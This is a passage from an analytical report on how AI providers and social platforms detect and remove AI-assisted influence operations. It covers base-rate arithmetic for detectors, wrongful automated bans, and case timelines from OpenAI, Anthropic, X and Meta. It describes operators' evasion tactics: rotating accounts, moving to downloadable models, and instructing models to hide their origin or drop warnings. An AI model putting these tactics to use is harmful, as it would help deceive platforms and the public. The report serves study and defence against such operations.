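A simulation can also make detection look harder than it is. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated version of Telegram, added similar campaigns and found that every detector failed. The simulated genuine channels typically scored about 40 times higher on the coordination measure than real ones, because the same AI model wrote all their posts in response to the same news. These simulations are therefore a poor guide to a detector's accuracy in practice. However, meaning-based detection could become less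 reliable on real platforms if genuine users also let a few AI models write most of their posts.

In two of those simulated runs, the detector wrongly flagged about 65 genuine channels, 11 of which had repeated the campaign's claims after seeing them. A platform that acted on the detector's results would have punished some of the people the campaign had influenced.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues examine what happens if operators use groups of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. They expect detectors that look for matching schedules or repeated text to become less useful, because such agents can differ in voice and habits while working toward the same goal. Detectors would then have to rely on how improbable the group's behavior is as a whole. The researchers recommend that platforms continuously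 scan live traffic for unlikely coordination, with public audits.

They concede that genuine grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of activity, and that operators will learn to imitate them. They don't think any detector can stop every operation, so they aim to make operations more expensive and easier to discover. They also describe how detection could easily come too late if agents harass a journalist or politician who leaves public life before anyone establishes that the critics were fake. Olejnik and colleagues similarly warn that the important signals may become clear only after a campaign has unfolded.

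### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

Continuous scanning would detect fake accounts sooner, but it would also test many genuine accounts. Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Among a million accounts, it flags 900 of the 1,000 fakes and 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine accounts, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are fake.

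The answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share p of all accounts that are fake:

share of flagged accounts that are fake = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p))

The formula gives between 5% and 21% for the shares of fake accounts in Smith and colleagues' four topics. It would give 98% if one account in three were fake, as in the least realistic mix in the first study they cite. A detector that performs very well in a published test can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags on a real platform.

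Waiting for a second signal greatly reduces wrongful flags if that signal is independent of the first. If each signal catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, a platform that acts only on accounts flagged by both would catch 81% of fake accounts and wrongly flag 0.01% of genuine ones.

| Rule for acting | Fake accounts caught | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
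|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Two independent signals | 810 | about 100 | 89% |
| Two signals, where the second wrongly confirms 30% of the first one's false alarms | 810 | 2,997 | 21% |

The platform misses 90 more fake accounts but spares nearly 9,900 genuine ones. Waiting a week for the second signal would be well worth it for the steady 180-day campaign modeled earlier, but not for a network built for the last days before an election.

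In the last row, the signals overlap. Similar wording and close timing often have the same innocent cause, many people reacting to the same news, so a detector that combines them gains much less than the second row suggests. Private login records are probably closer to independent of public posts, and so is evidence from an AI provider that one user wrote the posts of several supposedly unrelated accounts.

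While it waits, a platform could temporarily limit the reach of the suspected accounts' posts with a circuit breaker like the one Bak-Coleman and colleagues modeled. Genuine users flagged by the first signal would then lose some reach but keep their accounts.

### The cost of acting too soon

Reports in July 2026 of wrongful bans on Facebook and Instagram show how much harm a false alarm can do. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion and accused her of fraud and deception. A week later, it rejected her appeal and told her she couldn't request another review.

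Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then banned them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents and contacted its employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

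Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. It also said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised. If so, these cases are evidence about automated enforcement in general, not about Meta's latest models. None of the reported bans involved an influence operation.

Meta's percentages are also hard to interpret because they are relative, and the company hasn't said how often its reviewers or its models are wrong. If the detector in the example above improved by both of Meta's margins, it would catch 99% of fake accounts and wrongly flag 0.87% of genuine ones, but the share of flagged accounts that are fake would rise only from 8% to 10%. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), the company describes its figures as averages from its latest tests and says that users can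 appeal. Employees quoted in the article said that the AI systems often misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that staff cuts had made mistakes harder to correct.

On October 17, 2026, Meta mistakenly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, at the height of a day of action to encourage early voting. The account disappeared for about 90 minutes, and its administrators couldn't use it for several hours. By the time Meta restored it that evening, the coalition had lost the hours when its posts mattered most. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. If the first explanation was even partly right, the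 system treated a genuine movement's busiest day as a sign of manipulation.

Fast human review can limit this kind of damage. During Brazil's October 2026 presidential election, the winning candidate's campaign accused Meta of restricting its accounts. Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Extending that promise to everyone would take far more staff, and Wallace reports that Meta wants AI to handle at least 90% of enforcement for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026.

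## How long AI providers take to find influence operations

AI providers also have to avoid false alarms, but operators sometimes make that easier by describing the deception in writing. Someone in Bangladesh who used Claude to mass-produce invented stories for livestreams wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." A platform that sees only the finished videos has to infer the deception from how the accounts behave.

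### What prompts and work reports reveal

Operators reveal the most to a provider when they ask its model to write about the operation itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Chinese operation it nicknamed "Sneer Review". The operators had ChatGPT write comments for TikTok and X, then asked it to draft a performance review. The review explained how they had set up the network, including the timeline, target platforms and routine for maintaining accounts, and it closely matched the activity OpenAI saw from the accounts. KPBS (2025) reports that another Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write marketing material about its own work.

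A Philippine marketing company made a similar mistake in its "High Five" operation. It used ChatGPT to write sales pitches that mentioned five TikTok channels it had created to promote President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and OpenAI's investigators found all five. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the Chinese "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, in which a user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, but repeatedly named their employers and job titles in conversation.

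A provider can also see that one customer is writing for many supposedly independent sources. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account belonging to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. To readers and platforms, the sites would have looked like separate local newsrooms with their own reporters.

Many requests from influence operations look like ordinary work. People working for the Russian state outlets Sputnik and RT used Claude to translate stories and write headlines and screen captions, as any newsroom might. A Kenyan operator ordered political tweets in batches of 50 and used the same method to advertise retail brands. The requests that stood out were instructions to make tweets look spontaneous or to drop the model's warnings that a claim was unverified. A provider may have to read many ordinary requests before it finds one like these.

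Prompts can expose attempts to get real people banned. The Chinese law enforcement user whose status reports OpenAI read described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, then filing thousands of abuse reports against his replies. When OpenAI checked on November 29, 2025, Hui's account was restricted. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the abuse reports caused the restriction, but if they did, it had evidence that X's moderators would have needed to reverse it.

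### What providers miss

Since an AI provider can't follow posts onto social media, it may have only the operator's own figures for their reach. A Turkish company used Claude to manage a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. One of its dashboards showed millions of views and likes for a senior official's account. Anthropic couldn't check these figures, and they would have been a poor measure of real readership because customers could set how many artificial views each politician should receive.

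Providers also have gaps in what they can see when an operation uses other companies' tools. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes the return of "Stop News", a Russian operation the company had exposed a year earlier. The operators had ChatGPT write a video script, split it into two-sentence pieces and turn each piece into a prompt for another company's video generator. OpenAI doesn't know which one. The videos appeared on YouTube and TikTok, some with an AI-generated newsreader.

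### Dates in the published reports

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives exact ban dates for the operations in the table below, so the last column shows the narrowest window that other dates allow. For instance, OpenAI says that it disrupted the cases in its June 2025 report in the three months since its previous report, which came out on February 21 according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). The dates on OpenAI's web pages for single cases are unreliable. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) is dated February 1, although the company first published the case in the February 21 report.

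| Operation | Provider | First dated activity | Window for the ban | Published | Breakout Scale category | Time from first activity to ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "VAGue Focus" | OpenAI | X account resumes posting, mid-2024 | February 21 to June 5, 2025 | June 5, 2025 | Low Two | 8 to 11 months |
| "High Five" | OpenAI | Facebook accounts, mid-December 2024 | February 21 to June 5, 2025 | June 5, 2025 | Two | 10 to 25 weeks |
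| "Stop News" (return) | OpenAI | TikTok newsreader, January 2025 | By October 2025 | October 2025 | Two | At most 9 months |
| "Trolling Stone" | OpenAI | Facebook Pages, October 14, 2025 | November 2025 to February 2026 | February 2026 | Low Four | 3 to 20 weeks |
| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi | OpenAI | Request for a plan, mid-October 2025 | End of October 2025 to February 2026 | February 2026 | None given | 2 to 20 weeks |
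| "Tech and Tariffs" | OpenAI | X accounts, late 2025 | By June 10, 2026 | June 10, 2026 | One | At most 8 months |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Website, February 2025 | By August 25, 2026 | August 25, 2026 | Low Three | At most 18 months |
| "Bogus Bylines" | OpenAI | First article found, July 2025 | By October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | Four (articles) | At most 15 months |
| LKM news sites | Anthropic | X accounts, June 2025 | December 2025 to August 2026 | September 2026 | Two | 5 to 15 months |
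| Sputnik and RIA Novosti, Moldova | Anthropic | Claims before the vote of September 28, 2025 | December 2025 to August 2026 | September 2026 | None given | At least 9 weeks |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | Fake news site, May 10, 2026 | By August 2026 | September 2026 | Two | At most 16 weeks |

Rows marked "at most" give only an upper bound, and some of the start dates may be too late. The Turkish company's fake accounts, for example, may be older than its Malaysian news site. Other cases have no usable start date, including "Sneer Review", "No Bell" and most of Anthropic's.

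The LKM network is the only one for which the time to first detection, rather than to the ban, can be calculated. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on September 11, 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Most of the network's commenting accounts dated from June and July, so detection took about 10 to 15 weeks. But September 11 may only be the day the articles appeared, and Anthropic may have noticed the pattern later. If it did notice that day, it took at least 81 more days to ban the operator, since its report covers only disruptions from December onward. The network had published at least 8,913 articles by the time Anthropic assessed it, though few had drawn any visible engagement.

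Publication delays inflate the upper bounds on detection time. In an earlier case, *Operation “A2Z”* (2024), OpenAI cut off the operators in early June and described them four months later, in October. If it took as long to report "Tech and Tariffs", the ban came within about four months of the first accounts instead of eight.

The dates of investigators' checks can slightly narrow estimates of how long detection took. OpenAI recorded the follower count of the main "Stop News" account in August 2025, about two months before it published its findings, so it had found the operation by then, within eight months of the first newsreader video.

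The Moldovan case is the clearest failure in the table. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce Russian-language articles and spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election. Anthropic removed the account at least nine weeks after the vote, when the ban could protect only later elections. An editor turning local news into Russian articles was probably hard to distinguish from a legitimate journalist.

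### The Burke Institute

How long OpenAI took to find the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank, depends on whether one counts from the registration of its website or from its first articles. Someone registered the site in February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI announced its bans. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, checked archived copies and found that the site had published nothing before October 2025, less than 11 months before the bans. OpenAI's sample of the site's articles begins in September 2025, so either the archive missed some early pages or the operators backdated them.

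None of these dates shows when the operators started using ChatGPT. They had it write posts and comments, mostly in English, promoting the institute's articles, and told it to hide any sign that the writers were Russian. One also used it for German-language posts on a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), and another had it design logos for a dozen such channels. OpenAI's models did not generate the website's articles or country reports. If the promotional posts started in spring 2026, OpenAI may have found the operators within weeks.

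The investigation began with the social media posts, which led to the institute. OpenAI was examining the institute's website by July 17, 2026, so it found the site at least 39 days before publishing its findings. The site listed Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, as an expert without her involvement, and it also listed scholars who had died before the institute existed. Outsiders could have acted sooner, since an email to one of the living scholars would have raised doubts.

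The bans took away a convenient writing tool from the operators but didn't shut down the institute. It disputed the accusations, and Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* notes that the website was still publishing afterwards. Whoever runs the site had evidently read OpenAI's report, because after OpenAI pointed out that the site had credited an article on migration to a food scientist, someone changed the byline to one of its real authors. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but couldn't determine how they were connected to the Russian users.

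### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had publicly criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

The draft had six parts. Operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi and attack her position on immigration, partly by posing as foreign residents and emailing complaints to Japanese politicians. They would use fake accounts and local internet users to stir up anger over the cost of living. They would also accuse her of far-right leanings, turn attention from China to American tariffs, and spread positive comments about Inner Mongolia.

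The model refused, and the user did not return until the end of October, when they asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report covered the first five themes, left out Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. It also listed hashtags the operators had launched, including an unusual one meaning "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI used that hashtag to look for the campaign in public and found a YouTube channel created on October 27 and an account on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, that had posted all its cartoons the same day. The cartoons tied Takaichi to the far right and complained about the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farming. In November, the operators switched to a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag. They also began criticizing her in English after she suggested that Japan could offer military help if China attacked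 Taiwan. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

Hardly anyone saw the content OpenAI found. The YouTube channel posted the same video three times, and by November 28 no version had more than four views. Posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reactions, and the most-viewed cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user's assessment, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. This figure is plausible because operators have less reason to invent losses than to exaggerate successes. The removals also mean that OpenAI saw only the posts that had survived, and the removed ones may have drawn more attention.

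The refusal delayed the operators by two weeks at most. It was immediate, but the user still had access to ChatGPT at the end of the month. OpenAI hasn't disclosed when an investigator first looked at the account. A ban on the day of the request probably wouldn't have stopped the campaign, which ran without ChatGPT, and it would have prevented OpenAI from seeing the status report and the hashtag.

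The request was more valuable as a warning because it described the campaign's themes and methods about 12 days before the YouTube channel existed. Platforms could have used that time to watch for new accounts attacking Takaichi on those themes. However, many real Japanese voters were also criticizing her, and the request alone would not have identified any accounts.

### Moving to another model

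The operators behind the Takaichi campaign may already have had alternatives to ChatGPT. One of the user's monthly reports claimed that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese AI models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but if it is true, no company could have cut off their access to these models.

"A2Z" is the best example of an operation that depended on one supplier. Its operators connected their software directly to OpenAI's models, which wrote biographies for fake personas, analyzed other people's posts, drafted replies in many languages and proofread them. The replies often praised the government of Azerbaijan, but they covered so many other subjects that OpenAI suspected a commercial business was behind them. OpenAI identified about 150 accounts on X and Facebook. The largest had 222 followers, and some accounts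 had short conversations with real people. OpenAI rated the operation at the top of Category Two.

After the ban in early June 2024, the accounts that OpenAI had identified stopped posting and stayed silent through the European, British and French elections. Some resumed in late August, about 12 weeks later. A few of their new posts looked AI-generated but hadn't come from OpenAI's models, so the operators had probably switched to another model. The ban still led to a long pause at a useful time, though OpenAI had also shared its findings with other companies, and action by X or Facebook may explain part of it.

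The Chinese operation "Nine—emdash Line" relied on ChatGPT less, and its accounts on X kept posting after OpenAI's ban. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found some of these accounts in August 2025. X later suspended many of the accounts that had posted the AI-written material.

Switching AI providers has probably become easier since "A2Z". Anthropic found operators storing their aims, banned words and approved sources in text files that they reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. An operator could give the same files to another company's model with little extra work. Some operators can also stay with the same provider after a ban. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so banning one would have had little effect until Anthropic connected it to the others.

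Still, not all operators move to models beyond a provider's reach. The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI described in June 2026 used American AI to criticize American AI, and OpenAI couldn't explain the choice. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes an operation, probably Iranian, that returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI disrupted it in August 2024. When an operator returns, the provider has another chance to find the network and already has a record of how it behaves.

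### Where leads come from

Anthropic credits its own detection systems or investigations for seven of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report. The other two began with outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to an account producing material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI supplied the tip that led to the Kenyan operator after seeing banned users return to its own service.

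Meta's tips led OpenAI to "No Bell" and to "Uncle Spam", a Chinese operation that argued both sides of American disputes over tariffs. Meta had described the actor behind "Uncle Spam" in 2022, when Nimmo and Torrey reported that its accounts posted during Chinese office hours, while Americans slept. By 2025, the operators were asking ChatGPT for the best times to post. They may well have learned from Meta's report, which would be one drawback of exposing networks in detail.

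Tips can help a provider find an operation months sooner, but they usually come from someone who has already seen it in public. A provider that relies on them loses its main advantage, the chance to see a campaign before anything goes online. OpenAI said in 2024 that its early investigations had depended partly on years of detailed reporting by platforms and independent researchers.

The companies' statements about investigation speed cover the work after someone notices a suspicious account, not the time before. OpenAI estimated that AI tools had cut this work from weeks or months to days. In June 2025, it again described AI as a "force multiplier" for its investigators, without saying how much time it saved. Faster analysis might lead to more searches and so to earlier discoveries, but neither company has published figures showing this.

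### A realistic estimate

Providers probably take one to four months from the first visible activity to detect an operator who relies heavily on their models. This estimate is consistent with "High Five", "Trolling Stone", the Malaysian platform and, on the more favorable reading, the LKM sites. A ban may take longer, as it did with LKM. Detection could easily take more than six months when the operator uses the model only to polish articles or write an occasional promotional post. "Bogus Bylines" may have lasted more than a year.

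This estimate could be too low because it leaves out operations that were never detected. It could also be too high for routine cases, since a company has little reason to write up a clumsy network it banned after three days.

In the steady 180-day campaign from the earlier calculations, a ban after 30 days would prevent 83% of the posts, and a ban after 120 days would prevent 33%. If daily reach grew in proportion to the network's age, the earlier ban would prevent 97% of the total reach and the later one 56%. These figures apply only if the operator can't continue without the provider's model. In the Takaichi campaign, a ban would have had almost no benefit.

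A provider can realistically detect an operation within days when a user states its purpose openly, as in the Takaichi request. The model had already refused that request, and a provider could send such refusals straight to an investigator. Novelists, students and researchers also ask about influence operations, so a person would need to read the conversation before banning anyone. If the operator has other models available, the investigator's most useful next step would probably be to warn the platforms and keep watching the account.

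## How long platforms take to remove networks

Announcements are a poor guide to when platforms remove networks. OpenAI described a Chinese campaign against American data centers in early June 2026. X, where the campaign had posted, announced what may be the same network on August 27, but it had probably suspended the accounts soon after they posted in January. Outsiders who check which accounts are still online provide better evidence.

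### The "Data Center Bandwagon" case

OpenAI identified a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The operators wrote prompts in Chinese and asked for short English comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. Some of the comics were about a capacity auction, which sets what a power grid operator pays plants to be available when demand is high. Fake accounts posted the material on X with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts.

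In August, X said that its safety team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* quotes the statement and describes the posts, which included AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense and claims that data centers were raising household bills. X didn't name the accounts or say how many people had seen their posts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) noted the next day that X also hadn't made clear what it had done with the accounts.

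Linvill, the Clemson researcher, then noticed #capacityauction in X's screenshots and searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, presumably including posts without the hashtag, since the search found only about 1.5 posts per account. Linvill thinks X probably acted before the accounts could gain a following.

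| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Fake accounts post with #capacityauction, and X suspends them after two or three posts each, probably within days |
| Early June | OpenAI reports that it has banned the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators |
| August 27 | X announces the bot farm of 200,000 accounts |
| August 28 | Business Insider publishes Linvill's finding |

On this evidence, detection took days and the announcement took seven months. But a search of suspended accounts finds only those X caught, so it can't show how many X missed. Stan also had not seen the spreadsheet behind the finding.

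Nobody outside OpenAI and X can be sure that the two companies found the same network. The hashtag, subject and cartoons all match, and DiResta thinks X's accounts look like part of the network OpenAI exposed, but neither company has published a full list of accounts to compare. Other Chinese operators were also working on the theme. According to Radio Big Boy (2026), 119 fake accounts on ten platforms also posted AI-generated material about data centers, and the research firm Graphika linked them to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. Even if the 200 accounts match, the hashtag is no evidence about the other 199,800. DiResta asks what those accounts did, and whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation.

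OpenAI hasn't said when it banned the operators. If it did so in the spring, the platform acted first, even though OpenAI could have read the comments before anyone posted them. Similarly, in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, X seems to have suspended a group of the accounts independently of OpenAI's investigation. X could see new accounts behaving like a bot farm, while OpenAI saw requests for cartoons about electricity prices.

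The campaign almost certainly didn't turn Americans against data centers. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of respondents opposed building new data centers in their area in early August, 12 percentage points more than in February and March. The rise came after the posts had stopped. X's announcement drew 3.2 million views, which means far more people heard about the network than saw its posts.

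### Quick suspensions and slow ones

X removes a vast number of accounts without announcing each removal. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that an X executive told British members of parliament that the platform suspended 800 million accounts for manipulation and spam in 2024. That is about 2.2 million accounts a day, so the bot farm of 200,000 accounts equals a little over two hours of routine suspensions.

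Twitter was already quick to remove spam accounts in its early years. *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) studied 1.1 million accounts that Twitter had suspended over seven months. Twitter had suspended 77% of the spam accounts within a day of their first tweet, and fewer than 9% had formed relationships with regular users. The data center accounts fit this pattern, as do the almost 200 accounts that the Takaichi campaign's operators reported losing in its first few days.

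The 77% figure makes Twitter look faster than it was because it leaves out accounts that Twitter never caught. The study also covered spammers, who post a lot and care little about losing an account. Political operators can be more patient. Many of the Internet Research Agency's accounts started tweeting in 2015 and were still active in 2017. A single average for time to suspension would therefore be misleading, since platforms seem to catch disposable accounts within days, while accounts that survive this first screening can last for months or years.

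X made a second announcement on October 14, 2026, twenty days before the US midterm elections. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) quotes X's statement that it found the accounts through "proactive sweeps and investigations". X linked them to Iran, China and Russia without saying how many belonged to each, and said they had targeted candidates and public figures across the political spectrum. Sunil's account of the statement includes no audience figures or creation dates, so it doesn't show how long the networks had lasted.

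Removing a network twenty days before a vote can still be useful. If the network posts at a steady rate over the 180 days before the election, removal prevents only a ninth of its views. But if persuasion fades as quickly as it did in the month after the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, removal prevents nearly half of the effect that would remain on election day. This applies to the 13,000 accounts only if they had real readers, which X didn't establish.

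The sweep also missed some accounts. Sixteen days later, Graphika reported that Spamouflage was still active on X (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). One account with over 200,000 followers presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but now posted pro-China material and divisive content about the United States. Graphika couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked it or bought it. Platforms should deal first with accounts like this one, which already have a large audience.

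Linvill told Tang that Spamouflage had no chance of tipping a real political conversation. He thought it was better at suppressing speech, because its accounts often harass members of the Chinese diaspora. Audience size is a poor measure of how urgent it is to stop such harassment. An abusive message can harm a dissident even if no one else reads it, so even removal within days may come too late.

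Other platforms also publish removal counts that reveal little about speed. Google's *Influence operations bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists 1,763 YouTube channels removed from a Chinese network, 505 from a campaign tied to a Russian consulting firm and 132 from an Azerbaijani one. The Chinese entry describes an "ongoing investigation", so Google was still finding channels from a network it already knew, and the removal of such a network has no single date.

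### Buying fake engagement to see what survives

Researchers can measure how quickly platforms remove fake activity if they know when it began, and the easiest way to know is to buy the activity themselves. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Latvia, has done this since 2019. It pays commercial sellers for fake likes, comments, views and followers, then checks how much is still online.

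*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports on the sixth and newest test in a series by NATO StratCom COE, which made its purchases on seven platforms between September and November 2025. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* summarizes the results. The first test, reported in NATO StratCom COE's *How Social Media Companies Are Failing to Combat Inauthentic Behaviour Online* (2019), covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube.

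| | 2019 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €300 | About €252 |
| Fake engagement bought | About 54,400 items | Over 100,000 items |
| Accounts that delivered it | 18,739 identified | More than 30,000 |
| Still online after four weeks | About four-fifths of the engagement | Most of the accounts and engagement, on most platforms |

An item of fake engagement cost about half a euro cent in 2019 and a quarter of a cent in 2025. The comparison is rough because the mix of likes, views and comments affects the price, but replacing lost accounts is evidently not expensive for sellers.

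Four-fifths of the fake engagement remained after 28 days. If platforms removed it at a constant rate, half would remain after about 87 days (28 × ln 2 / ln 1.25). The true figure could be longer, because platforms tend to catch the obvious cases early and the rest slowly. In 2019 the center also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms. More than 95% of them were still active three weeks later, so user reports did very little to speed up removal.

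The exception in 2025 was VKontakte, the Russian social network, which removed 96% of the fake accounts. This shows that a platform can catch nearly all of this cheap activity within four weeks, but the test can't measure how many genuine users a platform bans by mistake.

Four weeks is a lenient deadline for removing fake likes. Operators buy likes to make a post look popular while people are still seeing it, and a typical tweet gets half of its first-day views within about 80 minutes. If a platform removes the likes on the third day, they have already had most of their effect. Bought followers, however, make an account look credible for as long as they stay.

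These tests don't directly measure how long covert networks last. The sellers' accounts deliver clicks to anyone who pays and rarely build a persona, so they should be easier to catch than a careful political operator. But a platform may have less reason to remove them quickly. It might also ignore fake likes when ranking posts but leave the likes in place, which would count as a failure in the test.

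Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a test much closer to an influence operation. For about four months from November 2024, they used AI-written personas to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The personas posted more than 1,700 comments, and some claimed to be a trauma counselor or a survivor of sexual assault. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers in 2025. By then, Reddit had reportedly caught 21 of the 34 accounts on its own.

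Losing three-fifths of its accounts would hurt a spam seller less than an operator who needs each persona to earn trust. But the surviving accounts kept persuading people for months until the researchers ended the experiment, whereas an operator would have had no reason to stop.

### Accounts that one platform removes and others leave up

Removing suspicious accounts is much easier for a platform that receives a list of them than for one that must find them itself. Meta publishes such lists. When it took down a large Chinese operation and several smaller ones in 2023, it also named accounts and websites on 16 other platforms. One week later, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group at the German Marshall Fund, checked which of those accounts and websites were still online.

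| Platform | Accounts in the list | Removed after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 62 | 95% |
| TikTok | Not given | 62% |
| Medium | 50 | 40% |
| X | 48 | 10% |
| Eleven others, including YouTube, Pinterest and LinkedIn | No more than 20 on any of those checked | None |

TikTok had removed a smaller share of the accounts until *The Guardian* asked about the Chinese ones. It then suspended those but left up three from Turkish campaigns. Reddit acted within a week on nearly all the accounts Meta had named, but it may have missed more than a third of the Zurich experiment's accounts over four months. Most of the delay in the Zurich case came from finding the accounts rather than deciding what to do about them.

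X was slower to act on a second list. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* tracks 90 X accounts that Meta named on November 30, 2023, and had linked to networks in China, Russia and Iran. X had removed four by February 16, 2024, when *The Washington Post* wrote about the accounts, and it suspended 81 more about 12 days later. Five were still active on April 25, including all three Iranian accounts.

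Most of the removals therefore came about 90 days after Meta published the names. Many of the Chinese accounts dated from May 2023 and were at least nine months old when X removed them, so nearly a third of their time on X came after Meta had named them. The Stanford researchers also found 21 similar accounts that Meta had not named. X suspended 11 of them at about the same time as the others and left ten up, which suggests that it looked only a little beyond Meta's list.

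The delay probably did little harm. The 85 Chinese accounts had 5,739 followers between them, or about 67 each, and their posts drew hardly any engagement. X may have given them low priority for that reason. But the Post's article seems more likely to have prompted the removal than any change in the accounts, and *The Guardian*'s question apparently had the same effect on TikTok. If platforms act in response to press attention, a network with a real audience that the press hasn't noticed could stay up for a long time.

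Follower counts on X were also a misleading measure of the Russian accounts' audiences. Military Wave had 54 followers on X and 31,230 subscribers on Telegram. Removal from X alone had little effect on an operator whose audience was elsewhere. People's Press lost its X account, but accounts with the same name stayed active on TikTok (13,200 followers) and Telegram (5,437). The TikTok account appeared to replace an earlier one that Meta had named. Its most popular video, of a safari, had 7.9 million views, but most of its posts had a few hundred.

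### Why a platform may wait

Each platform has to find its own evidence that an account broke its rules. X, for example, doesn't have the login records and other private signals that Meta uses. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that X and TikTok may have disagreed with Meta's findings, failed to confirm them or limited the accounts in ways that outsiders couldn't see. They also suggest that companies may no longer be sharing information as they once did.

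Finding out who is responsible for a network takes longer than finding out that its accounts are fake. A platform can see internet addresses, devices and login patterns, which may show that a network operates from China. As DiResta points out, that doesn't always establish who runs it or whether a government directed it. Investigators can sometimes trace a network only as far as a contractor, as happened with the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators and Meta's Moldovan network. Platforms that remove accounts for deceptive conduct can do so before they know who is responsible. They need that information for the announcement, and a careful announcement can come months after the suspensions.

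Companies can find networks faster when they share information. Meta publishes technical details of the networks it removes, such as website addresses, and its tips led OpenAI to two operations. But by early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the industry's arrangements for sharing such information, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited by DiResta. She also finds it remarkable that nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report and X's announcement. The delay probably didn't keep any accounts online, since X had suspended the ones Linvill found, but it left the public without an explanation of how the two findings fitted together.

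Operators can also read public lists and abandon the named accounts before other platforms have examined the evidence. A private exchange avoids this, but outsiders cannot check who received a warning or how long each recipient took to act on it.

### Fewer people looking

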